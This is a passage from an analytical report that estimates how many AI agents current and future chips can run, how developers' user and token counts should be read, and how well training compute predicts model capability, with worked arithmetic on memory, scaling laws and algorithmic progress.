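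The gap arises because GPT-5 does very little arithmetic per token compared with the brain's computation. A day of computing at the brain's rate would be enough for between 140 million and 860 million GPT-5 tokens, while the model needs at most 8 million for a day of METR's tasks. The comparison also counts everything a brain does besides the task, such as seeing and controlling the body.

That makes the brain method a poor way to count workers that already exist, since their token use can be measured. It is more useful for estimating how many human-level systems future hardware might run, since there is no such system to measure. Even then, any error in the uncertain figure for the brain's compute changes the answer by the same factor. If 10^14 FLOP per second is enough to do what a brain does, the same hardware supports a million workers.

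### Fitting sessions into memory

Memory often runs out before arithmetic capacity, especially for agents. To write each token, a model uses intermediate results from every earlier token in the session. Recomputing them each time would be slow, so the server stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. Sessions in a batch share one set of weights, but each needs its own cache, which grows as the session gets longer. Weights and caches share the limited high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast, expensive memory beside an AI chip's processor.

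sessions = (memory − weights) ÷ cache per session

This calculation requires the example model's total number of parameters, not just the active ones. Suppose it has 1 trillion parameters in total, at one byte each, so the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. Suppose also that each session has 50,000 tokens of context and needs 100 kilobytes of cache per token, or 5 gigabytes in all. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group of 16 has 1,280. The weights leave 280 gigabytes for caches, enough for 56 sessions. The developer's 10,000 chips make 625 such groups and could run 35,000 instances, compared with 400,000 if the chips' arithmetic speed were the only limit.

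Arranging the chips in groups of 32 halves the number of copies of the weights they store and leaves each group 1,560 gigabytes free, enough for 312 sessions. This raises the total to about 97,000 instances on the same chips. But the chips in a group constantly exchange data, so large groups need very fast connections.

Memory also limits speed. An H100 can read about 3.6 terabytes a second, so it can read its full 80 gigabytes about 45 times a second, and each session gets at most 45 tokens a second. At that rate, chips generating text would use only 3% of their peak arithmetic speed in groups of 16 and 9% in groups of 32. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes an even less efficient case, in which a system uses little of its arithmetic capacity or reading speed because it has no room for more sessions.

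The length of a typical session is therefore a major assumption, and benchmarks give different figures for it. The coding agents in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) averaged roughly 27,000 input tokens per request. In the recorded sessions behind SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the median was 88,000, and one request in ten had more than 272,000. About two-thirds fewer sessions would fit in the same space at 88,000 tokens than at 27,000. Operators can keep more sessions open by moving the caches of waiting ones to ordinary memory, which is cheaper and slower, but they generally have to move a session's cache back before the model can continue writing.

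### How many agents the coming chips could run

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) estimates how many agents the world's new hardware could support. The estimate is based on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Li and Bye used projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to NVIDIA's GB300 the industry could produce, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They count each uninterrupted session as one agent, so an agent in their estimate is the same as an instance.

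For the most capable models, Li and Bye found that such agents would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times an employee's 40, so these figures correspond to about 33 million to 167 million agents. The comparison doesn't account for how fast or how well the agents work.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese open-weight model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 57 times as many. NVIDIA lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and says the V4 models were designed to use 90% less KV cache and 73% fewer FLOP per token than DeepSeek's V3.2. If caches took up all the memory, the cache reduction alone would allow ten times as many sessions.

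Anyone can measure DeepSeek's memory use, because its weights are public. Leading American developers don't publish comparable details, so estimates for their models rely on guesses about model size and cache size. This probably makes the range for frontier agents less reliable than the DeepSeek figure, though the range is more relevant to what the most capable systems could do.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion the upper bound. That seems too strong, since Li and Bye reached the number with their central hardware assumption, and more chips or a smaller model would raise it. The hardware count is also uncertain. In a related dataset on memory shipments, Epoch AI had to model the split between NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips, whose memory differs, because NVIDIA reports their sales together.

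The power supply does not rule out the figure of 1.9 billion agents. The best system in Artificial Analysis's tests ran 91,507 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, according to the news site Forkast. At that density, the chips for 1.9 billion agents would need about 21 gigawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that all AI data centres would need about 60 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

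Demand is a more serious obstacle. Li and Bye calculated that their main estimate would imply yearly revenue of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion if only a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices. Leading developers would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 even if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year. So prices may fall, much of the capacity may go to training and other work, or some of it may sit idle. Construction delays could also keep chips out of service after they ship. In any of these cases, far fewer agents would run than the hardware allows.

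### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

Dean's *Compute Forecast* is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The forecast's summary projects that by the end of 2027 a single leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of an AI researcher, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second.

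Dean shows the arithmetic for an earlier, larger model with 10 trillion parameters, on an imagined chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take 5 terabytes. Setting aside another 1.8 terabytes for other purposes leaves 11 terabytes for caches, enough for 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens each. Counting each session as a copy, a thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies. To generate the next token for all its copies, a chip must read the weights and caches, 16 terabytes in total. At 720 terabytes a second, each copy generates 45 tokens a second.

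The company could instead spread each set of weights over ten chips and run only ten sessions on each set. The thousand chips would then support 1,000 copies, each generating 1,350 tokens a second. These copies would be 30 times as fast as the slow ones, but together they would generate only about a fifteenth as many tokens. Many research tasks can't be split up, however, and for those a few fast copies may achieve more.

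Dean's forecast lies between these extremes, but its summary and detailed table give slightly different pictures. The table projects 600,000 copies in the last quarter of 2027, each producing 430 tokens, or about 320 words, a second. Together they would produce less than 40% as much text as the million copies in the summary. Both figures are within the uncertainty of such a forecast, but anyone who quotes the million should know that the supporting table gives a lower number.

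The hardware forecast looked reasonable at the end of 2025. Dean had assumed that the leading company would average 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 4 million in 2026, and OpenAI's roughly 1.7 million falls between the two. The forecast number of copies is more speculative. It depends on a chip that did not exist when Dean wrote, and on the best model shrinking from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027 as AI researchers find better methods. It also depends on short sessions. With the 88,000-token median that SemiAnalysis recorded, the 440,000 slow copies in the worked example would fall to 100,000.

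The 6% share is also a choice. Dean expected the company to give 35% of its compute to experiments, because AI researchers would be of little use without chips to test their ideas on. A company that used its copies for something else could run many more.

### Why inference capacity has grown faster than compute

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed and ignore memory, so they are a poor guide to how many agents a set of chips can run. The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because its arithmetic speed is about the same as the H100's, but Dean lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with an average of 90 for two versions of the H100.

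Adding memory also increases the number of sessions more than proportionally. On eight chips with 192 gigabytes each, the example model's weights leave 536 gigabytes for caches, enough for 107 sessions. With 50% more memory per chip, 1,304 gigabytes are free, enough for 260 sessions, because the weights take up no more room than before. Real systems behave similarly. SemiAnalysis found that NVIDIA's B200 had room in fast memory for 22 million tokens of DeepSeek V4 Pro's cache, or 250 sessions at the 88,000-token median. The B300, a later chip with more memory, had room for about twice as many.

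To account for such differences, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index that reflects memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If both rates held for a second year, agent capacity would be 21 times its starting level and compute about 7 times. A projection of the number of agents from compute alone would then be too low by a factor of three.

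Tests of individual systems show the same pattern. Forkast reports that NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, which links 72 chips, ran roughly 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200. By Dean's figures, 16-bit arithmetic per watt improved only about 1.5-fold between the two chip generations. Some of the 20-fold gain may come from better tuning. NVIDIA submitted its own configuration for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis built the one for the H200 and cautions that it may have more room for improvement.

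But capacity can grow faster than the number of agents. An index of this kind compares chips on a given workload. If developers move to larger models or give their agents longer sessions, each instance uses more compute, which takes up part of the new capacity.

### Which assumptions matter most

The estimates range from tens of thousands to nearly 2 billion, and much of that spread comes from counting different things on different hardware. Each estimate depends mostly on one or two assumptions.

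| Estimate | Result | Assumption that moves it most | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget, example model | 38,000 instances for a year | Whether the chips keep running after the budget is spent | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | 7 million workers | Tokens in a human working day (240,000 to 8 million) | 33-fold |
| Li and Bye, chips made in 2025–2027 | 33 million to 167 million agents | Which model the agents use | 11-fold to 57-fold |
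| Dean, one company in late 2027 | 600,000 to 1 million copies | How fast each copy must run | Up to 440-fold |

Better data on chips would narrow only some of these ranges. The largest effect in the table comes from the speed an operator chooses, which the operator can change in software without buying hardware. A company can also switch from a frontier model to a cheap one and may get dozens of times as many agents from the same chips, though each will probably be less capable.

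## Counting users and reach

A model's reach is how many people, organisations and software systems use it, which cannot be inferred from the number of running instances. Companies publish more about reach than about instances because large user numbers attract customers and investors, but they choose which figures to release and how to define them.

### People who use the apps

The largest published counts are for chat apps. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026) puts the company's "collective" total at 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Alphabet announced that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up 350 million from a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026).

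A monthly count includes people who don't use an app every week. If 600 million people use an app every week and another 400 million use it one week in four, the app has 1 billion monthly users but only 700 million weekly ones. Because OpenAI's count is weekly and Google's is monthly, OpenAI leads by more than the two announcements suggest. News reports often drop the distinction. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), for example, says only that Gemini had reached 1 billion users. The two companies also have fewer than 2.2 billion users between them, since many people use both apps.

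Weekly counts also treat every user alike. Someone who asks ChatGPT for one recipe adds one to the total, as does someone whose agent works all week. At 50 tokens a second, an agent that never pauses writes about 30 million tokens in a week. That equals about 7,500 chat messages, at the 4,000 tokens per message that Epoch AI assumed in its estimate of OpenAI's output. OpenAI now offers such agents, called dots. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working while its user is away, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结* (2026), a Chinese summary of the launch.

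Few people use agents so far. 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure of more than 35 million weekly users for its agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex, equal to about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Agents probably produce a far higher share of the text, since Codex already produced most of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output for enterprise customers in June.

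Message counts reflect how often people use a chatbot, which counts of weekly users miss. If someone who used ChatGPT every Monday starts using it every day, the number of weekly users stays the same. This omission is substantial, since Stewart reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. But message counts don't measure well how much work agents do, and companies seldom publish them. The ChatGPT total that Epoch AI used dates from June 2025.

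### Tokens processed

Token totals capture heavy use better than user counts do. OpenAI has published several for its API, which other companies' software uses. Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025) recorded the figures for 2023 and October 2025 during the company's keynote, and OpenAI (2025) also published the October figures. OpenAI announced a later total when GPT-5.4 was its main model.

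| | 2023 | October 2025 | 2026, with GPT-5.4 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 100 million | Over 800 million | Over 900 million | 1.2 billion |
| API tokens per minute | 200 million | 6 billion | Over 15 billion | – |
| Developers | 2 million a week | 4 million who "have built with OpenAI" | – | – |

Between the first column and the third, weekly users grew ninefold and API tokens grew 75-fold. Anyone who tracked only users would have missed most of the growth in use. The developer figures can't be compared because OpenAI changed the definition. The later figure counts everyone who has ever built something with its models, so the number of weekly developers could have risen or fallen.

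Google's API traffic reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up 40% in three months, according to Rijo. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day, nearly 50% more than all of Google's products reportedly processed a day in July 2025.

These totals probably include the models' input as well as their output. OpenAI's 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 comes to 8.6 trillion a day, while Epoch AI's estimate for the same period included only about 4 trillion a day for API output. The two figures are consistent if more than half of OpenAI's total was input.

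Agents can greatly inflate counts of input tokens. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each adding 1,000 tokens to its session, and its software resends the whole session to the model at every step. The session ends up 50,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 1.3 million tokens. A company that counts every processed token reports about 25 times as many as the session contains. Token totals also give a token from a small, cheap model the same weight as one from GPT-6 Astra.

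### Customers and the products they build

Anthropic is a minor company by number of consumers. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 5.4% of American internet users will use Anthropic's Claude models weekly in 2026, compared with 21.8% for Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT. But Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers in April, according to Ramp figures cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Ramp issues company payment cards, so its figures cover only its own clients' purchases.

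A "customer" can be almost any size. The research firm Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and $26.1 billion in total. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the remaining 26% of revenue. That averages roughly $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one. A large customer may be a bank whose staff use Claude, or a software company whose product gives millions of people access to Claude. Other customers may never deal with Anthropic, because Amazon and Google resell its models through their clouds (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026).

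Revenue is a poor substitute for any of these counts, partly because one client can spend so much. An AI consultant told Axios about a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The price of a fixed level of AI performance also fell about 13-fold a year, according to work by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that Stewart summarises. At that rate, a company could sell about 13 times as much of the same performance a year later for the same revenue.

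Counting the products built on a model gives some idea of its indirect reach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to carry out general tasks largely on its own, be usable by the public without programming skills, and either attract wide public interest or come from an important developer. The index excludes company-internal products. It covers 45 fields for each agent, based on public documents and corrections from developers rather than tests of the agents.

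Staufer and colleagues concluded that nearly all 30 agents they studied rely on three model families: GPT, Claude and Gemini. This may slightly overstate the concentration, since five of the agents come from companies incorporated in China, and they also report that Chinese developers run their own models. Their selection criteria also favoured large and well-known developers. But Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into use, and 17 relied on closed models, most often Claude or GPT.

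These three families therefore reach more people than the users of their owners' apps. HubSpot, which sells software to sales and marketing teams, offers agents that run only on OpenAI's models. An employee who uses one of these agents is using OpenAI's models, but is presumably not included in OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion users. Adding up the users of every such product would overcount, because an agent that combines several models would add the same person to each model's total. In a survey that Pan and colleagues ran alongside their interviews, 59% of deployed agents combined several models.

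### Use that no public figure includes

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer see who runs them, and download counts are a weak guide to how much the model is used. A company can download a model once and run it on a thousand servers, while an automated system may download the same file every time it starts a new machine. Many people who download a model use it only once or not at all.

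Developers' revenue is a poor measure of how much these copies are used, because people who run a model on their own hardware need not pay its developer. According to Stewart, six leading Chinese AI companies, several of which release open-weight models, together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Their models' share of use could be much larger. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, the three teams that chose open models had reasons such as workloads so large that paid models were too expensive, or rules against sharing sensitive data. Both kinds of use tend to stay on private machines, and the large workloads can involve a great many tokens.

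Public counts also exclude developers' use of their own models. Staff can run a model for months before its release, with far more compute per person than any subscriber gets. Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on coding agents has risen sharply, which is evidence that this use is growing but doesn't show how many instances are involved. The figures above would not include the laboratory in the earlier example, which has forty researchers and a very large model.

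### What agents are allowed to do

Two assistants that each have a million users have the same reach, even if one can only read its users' calendars and the other can spend their money. Permissions are a second dimension of breadth, and they affect how much harm a widely used assistant could do.

The largest study of AI agents' tools is *How are AI agents used?* (2026), by Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute. Tools are functions an agent can call to read or change something outside itself. Most come in small programs called MCP servers, named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Stein searched two public sources for servers published between November 2024 and February 2026, and used a language model to discard entries that were not real servers. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

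The language model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because developers adopted tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools supported work of medium consequence, but finance was an exception. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

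The direction of these trends is more reliable than the percentages. Stein had download data for only 3,854 servers. A download records an installation, but the agent may never call the tool. Stein also credited each download to every tool on the server, so a server with thirty tools counts thirty times as much as a server with one. The figures omit private tools and most tools that run on a provider's own machines. The location data cover only 528 servers, all from one download registry, and the paper gives the American share as about 50% in its results but 57% in its conclusion.

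The number of published tools is an even weaker measure of use, because agents now help write them. In February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs of AI assistance, up from 6% in January 2025. Stein's method is most useful as an early warning. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built one into their products.

Agents with access to powerful tools are not always free to use them. In Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about half mainly served the organisation's own employees. The survey drew on the researchers' professional networks, so it may describe unusually careful teams. Still, it suggests that many organisations were limiting what agents could do without human intervention while the supply of powerful tools was growing.

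Staufer and colleagues found much looser limits in some products. They graded autonomy from level 1, where the user directs each step, to level 5, where the user only watches. Ordinary chat assistants were at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents were at levels 4 and 5. Business agents often ran at levels 3 to 5 once a company had set them up, and an incoming email could start some of them with no person involved. Several browser agents asked for approval only before risky steps such as logging in or paying.

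Website owners can't easily count the agents that visit their sites. Only seven of the 30 agents publish stable identifiers that let a website recognise them, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a shop that tried to count its agent visitors would miss many. Public documents don't make up for this, since Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety.

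### What developers would have to publish

Counting reach properly would require several figures for the same period, with definitions that stay fixed from year to year, and developers hold only some of the data. Any law that applies above a certain number of users also needs fixed definitions.

| Figure | Who has the data |
|---|---|
| People using each app daily, weekly and monthly, with duplicates removed | Developer |
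| Tokens read and tokens written, separately for each model | Developer, and clouds that resell the model |
| Hours that agents ran, and the share due to the heaviest 1% of users | Developer, for its own products |
| Staff use, including use of unreleased models | Developer |
| People who use other companies' products built on the model | The companies that sell those products |
| Share of agent sessions that could change outside systems, and how many steps needed approval | Whoever operates the agent |
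| Tokens written by open-weight copies | Whoever runs each copy |

The share of use that comes from the heaviest users may be the most informative single figure to add, because it would distinguish a billion occasional questions from a few million agents that run continuously. Developers that bill by the token must already measure use by customer, so they should be able to produce this figure easily. A developer could require large customers that build products on its model to report their user numbers, though many would regard those numbers as trade secrets.

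The use of open-weight models is harder to measure because some copies run on private hardware, where use can be counted only if the owners report it. Companies that host these models for paying customers could publish token totals for each model, which would give a minimum for its use.

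## How well compute predicts what a model can do

The case for using training compute as a proxy for risk starts from the claim that models trained with more compute can do more. This holds well for models that one developer trained at about the same time and less well across developers. Over several years, it fails badly unless one corrects for better methods.

### From compute to prediction error

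The claim rests on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size and training data to its loss. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and found that one equation fitted their losses closely:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because no model can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the avoidable loss, which shrinks as developers add parameters and tokens. DeepMind estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

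The table applies the equation to the example model, treated as dense, and to two variants, one with a tenth as many parameters and tokens and one with ten times as many.

| Training compute | Loss | Avoidable loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2×10^23 FLOP | 2.00 | 0.31 | 13.5% |
| 1.2×10^25 FLOP | 1.84 | 0.15 | 15.9% |
| 1.2×10^27 FLOP | 1.76 | 0.07 | 17.1% |

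Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the avoidable loss, so developers can forecast the loss of a large training run from a series of smaller ones. The numbers here illustrate the shape of the curve but are not predictions for real models, because the constants depend on DeepMind's data and methods and the example model is far larger than any in the original experiment.

### From prediction error to skills

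A model that predicts text better has usually picked up more of what the text is about, including grammar, facts and the steps of an argument, so a rise in the typical probability from 13.5% to 17.1% can mean more than it appears to. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Across 31 public models from different organisations, average scores on 12 benchmarks rose almost in a straight line with the models' ability to compress text, which is another way of measuring prediction.

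Individual skills improve less predictably than loss. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 0.5% of the time, while one with 99% accuracy per step finishes it 61% of the time. Anyone who recorded only finished tasks would see a sudden jump, even if accuracy per step had improved steadily. The loss curve doesn't show where such jumps will occur. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that when OpenAI published its losses, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

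A test of the whole chain therefore needs a broad score. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a single benchmark can't separate a bad model from a terrible one if both score 0%, or two excellent models if both score 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines nearly 40 benchmarks of differing difficulty into one number. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model can complete about half the time.

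*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds the company's internal benchmarks. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the losses of the company's models since 2023. His post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. A Chinese news report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the loss and AECI score for seven recent models, three of them unreleased. The losses range from 0.250 down to 0.225, and the scores from 169.9 up to 186.3. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score.

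That record is impressive, but it covers only the second step, from loss to capability. Anthropic gave no compute figure for any of the seven.

### Comparing developers and years

Direct evidence on how compute relates to ECI scores is patchy. One comment in a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* noted that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Usable figures exist for a few models. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI. The compute figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B come from applying the usual formula to the parameter and token counts their developers published.

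| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | 126.2 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.6×10^25 | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | 133.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.2×10^26 to 5.7×10^26 | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 146.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | Probably under 2×10^24 | 145.0 |

Without the two Chinese models, the order by compute would match the order by score. DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Llama 3.1-405B, used about an eleventh of the compute and scored four points higher, although the 90% intervals for the two scores overlap. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, in the last row, is a more extreme case, with only 3 billion active parameters. Even if Alibaba had trained it on 100 trillion tokens, the formula would give 1.8×10^24 FLOP, less than 1/250 of the estimate for Grok 4. It scored two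 points lower than Grok 4, which is within the margin of error.

Even models released in the same month can differ widely in training compute while scoring about the same. In September 2023, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, and the French company Mistral released a model with 7 billion parameters. Their ECI scores are within a tenth of a point of each other. Mistral did not publish its token count, but it would have had to train on about 90 trillion tokens to match Falcon's compute, far more than any developer was known to use at the time.

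When a small model matches a much larger one, the two have sometimes used similar amounts of training compute, and the match is then evidence against parameter count as a predictor, not against compute. Llama 3.1-8B scored 115.4 in July 2024, slightly more than the 113.6 of Llama 2-70B, which is nearly nine times as large and a year older. But Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and the large one on 2 trillion, so their training compute was similar, at 7.2×10^23 and 8.4×10^23 FLOP.

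### Algorithmic progress and a fixed line

Developers keep finding architectures, training recipes and ways of selecting data that achieve the same loss with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) measured this by fitting scaling laws, with an added term for publication date, to more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. Growth in compute contributed more to the improvement over that period than better algorithms did.

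The interval runs from a 1.5-fold reduction in required compute per year (halving every 22 months) to a 64-fold reduction (halving every 2 months). Later estimates have not narrowed it much. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a figure near the fast end for "catch-up" progress, the fall in compute needed to match what another developer has already done. A commenter on that post found 16-fold to 26-fold reductions plausible for cost but thought the method overestimated catch-up progress.

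The choice of starting point can inflate estimates of how quickly training methods improve. If a developer trains a model inefficiently, later models can match it more easily with less compute. The drop in training compute from Grok 4 to Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B would imply an improvement of well over a thousandfold a year, a rate nobody proposes. Distillation can also inflate estimates, since some of the apparent improvement in methods may come from compute used to train the teacher model.

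If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls g-fold a year, a capability that takes C FLOP now will take C ÷ g^t FLOP in t years. The table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly reduction | Needed after 1 year | Needed after 3 years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (halving in 22 months) | 6.9×10^25 | 3.2×10^25 | 6 years |
| 2.8-fold (halving in 8 months) | 3.5×10^25 | 4.4×10^24 | 27 months |
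| 16-fold | 6.3×10^24 | 2.4×10^22 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7×10^24 | 4.6×10^20 | 7 months |

At the central rate, a regulator who cut a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would have to cut it by another factor of ten a little over two years later to keep covering the same capabilities. The rate in the bottom row is hard to believe as a long-run trend, because it implies that within three years a developer could match a current 10^26 FLOP model with less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. Such rates may describe a short burst of catching up, but forecasters should not extend them for years.

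### What a falling price adds

Prices offer a more recent measurement, since outsiders can see what companies charge. In *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman (2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and measured how quickly the lowest price of reaching a given score fell. At that rate, a dollar's worth of performance costs about 8 cents a year later, which is a 13-fold drop.

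The best-known example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) comes from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science. Roodman and Bye estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for 30 cents a question in January 2025, though in the ECI data that is the release date of the smaller o3-mini, and o3 came out in April. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, calculates this as a 725-fold decline. The example is unusually favourable, since the average rate would have produced only about a 40-fold decline over the same months, to three quarters of a cent.

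Roodman and Bye report that AI's price has fallen six times as fast as the price of compute. If they are comparing logarithmic rates, the only reading that fits their other comparisons, the price of compute fell by a factor of about 1.5 each year. Dividing that out of the fall in AI's price leaves a factor of about 8.5 a year for everything else, which includes algorithmic progress, such as smaller models and better serving software, but also any change in profit margins.

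A fall in price does not translate directly into a fall in training compute. With the same training compute, a developer can train a model with a tenth of the parameters on ten times the tokens, and each token then costs about a tenth as much to generate. If the smaller model performs as well, the price of that performance has fallen about tenfold with no change in training compute. The 13-fold figure is therefore better evidence of how many people can afford a capability than of how far a training-compute threshold has drifted.

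### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. This is the clearest evidence so far that frontier capability doesn't require a record-sized training run. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute. backslashN reports a later clarification that the totals include post-training.

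Epoch AI scored seven Claude models released between February and July 2026, and the lowest score was 152.2. Grok 4, with an estimated 5×10^26 FLOP, scored 146.9 in July 2025. Whichever models McCandlish meant, any of the seven that used less than 10^26 FLOP beat Grok 4 with less than a fifth of its estimated compute.

McCandlish did not name any model on either side of the line, give compute totals, or split them between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The statement also doesn't specify how Anthropic counts synthetic data or whether any of these models learned from a larger one. Most important, the strongest models may be among the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the wording is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models using more than 10^26 FLOP, and *My picture of the present in AI* contains an outside guess of about 10^27 FLOP for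 Mythos. If these models did exceed 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic still relied on its largest runs for its most capable models, and the disclosure shows only how much it could do with smaller ones.

Outsiders' estimates deserve caution. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 series used 3×10^26 FLOP, but lowered that figure after the announcement. Anthropic also has an interest in the subject. McCandlish believes that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their figures, and used the disclosure to argue for a lower legal threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in 2025, when it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell below 10^26 FLOP.

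By 机器之心's account, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limits on the speed of its research. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Anthropic's spending supports this. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's compute bill at $433 million for all of 2023, less than a twentieth of what it spent in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Compute may still predict which companies will lead, even as the size of a single run becomes a worse guide to how capable the resulting model is.

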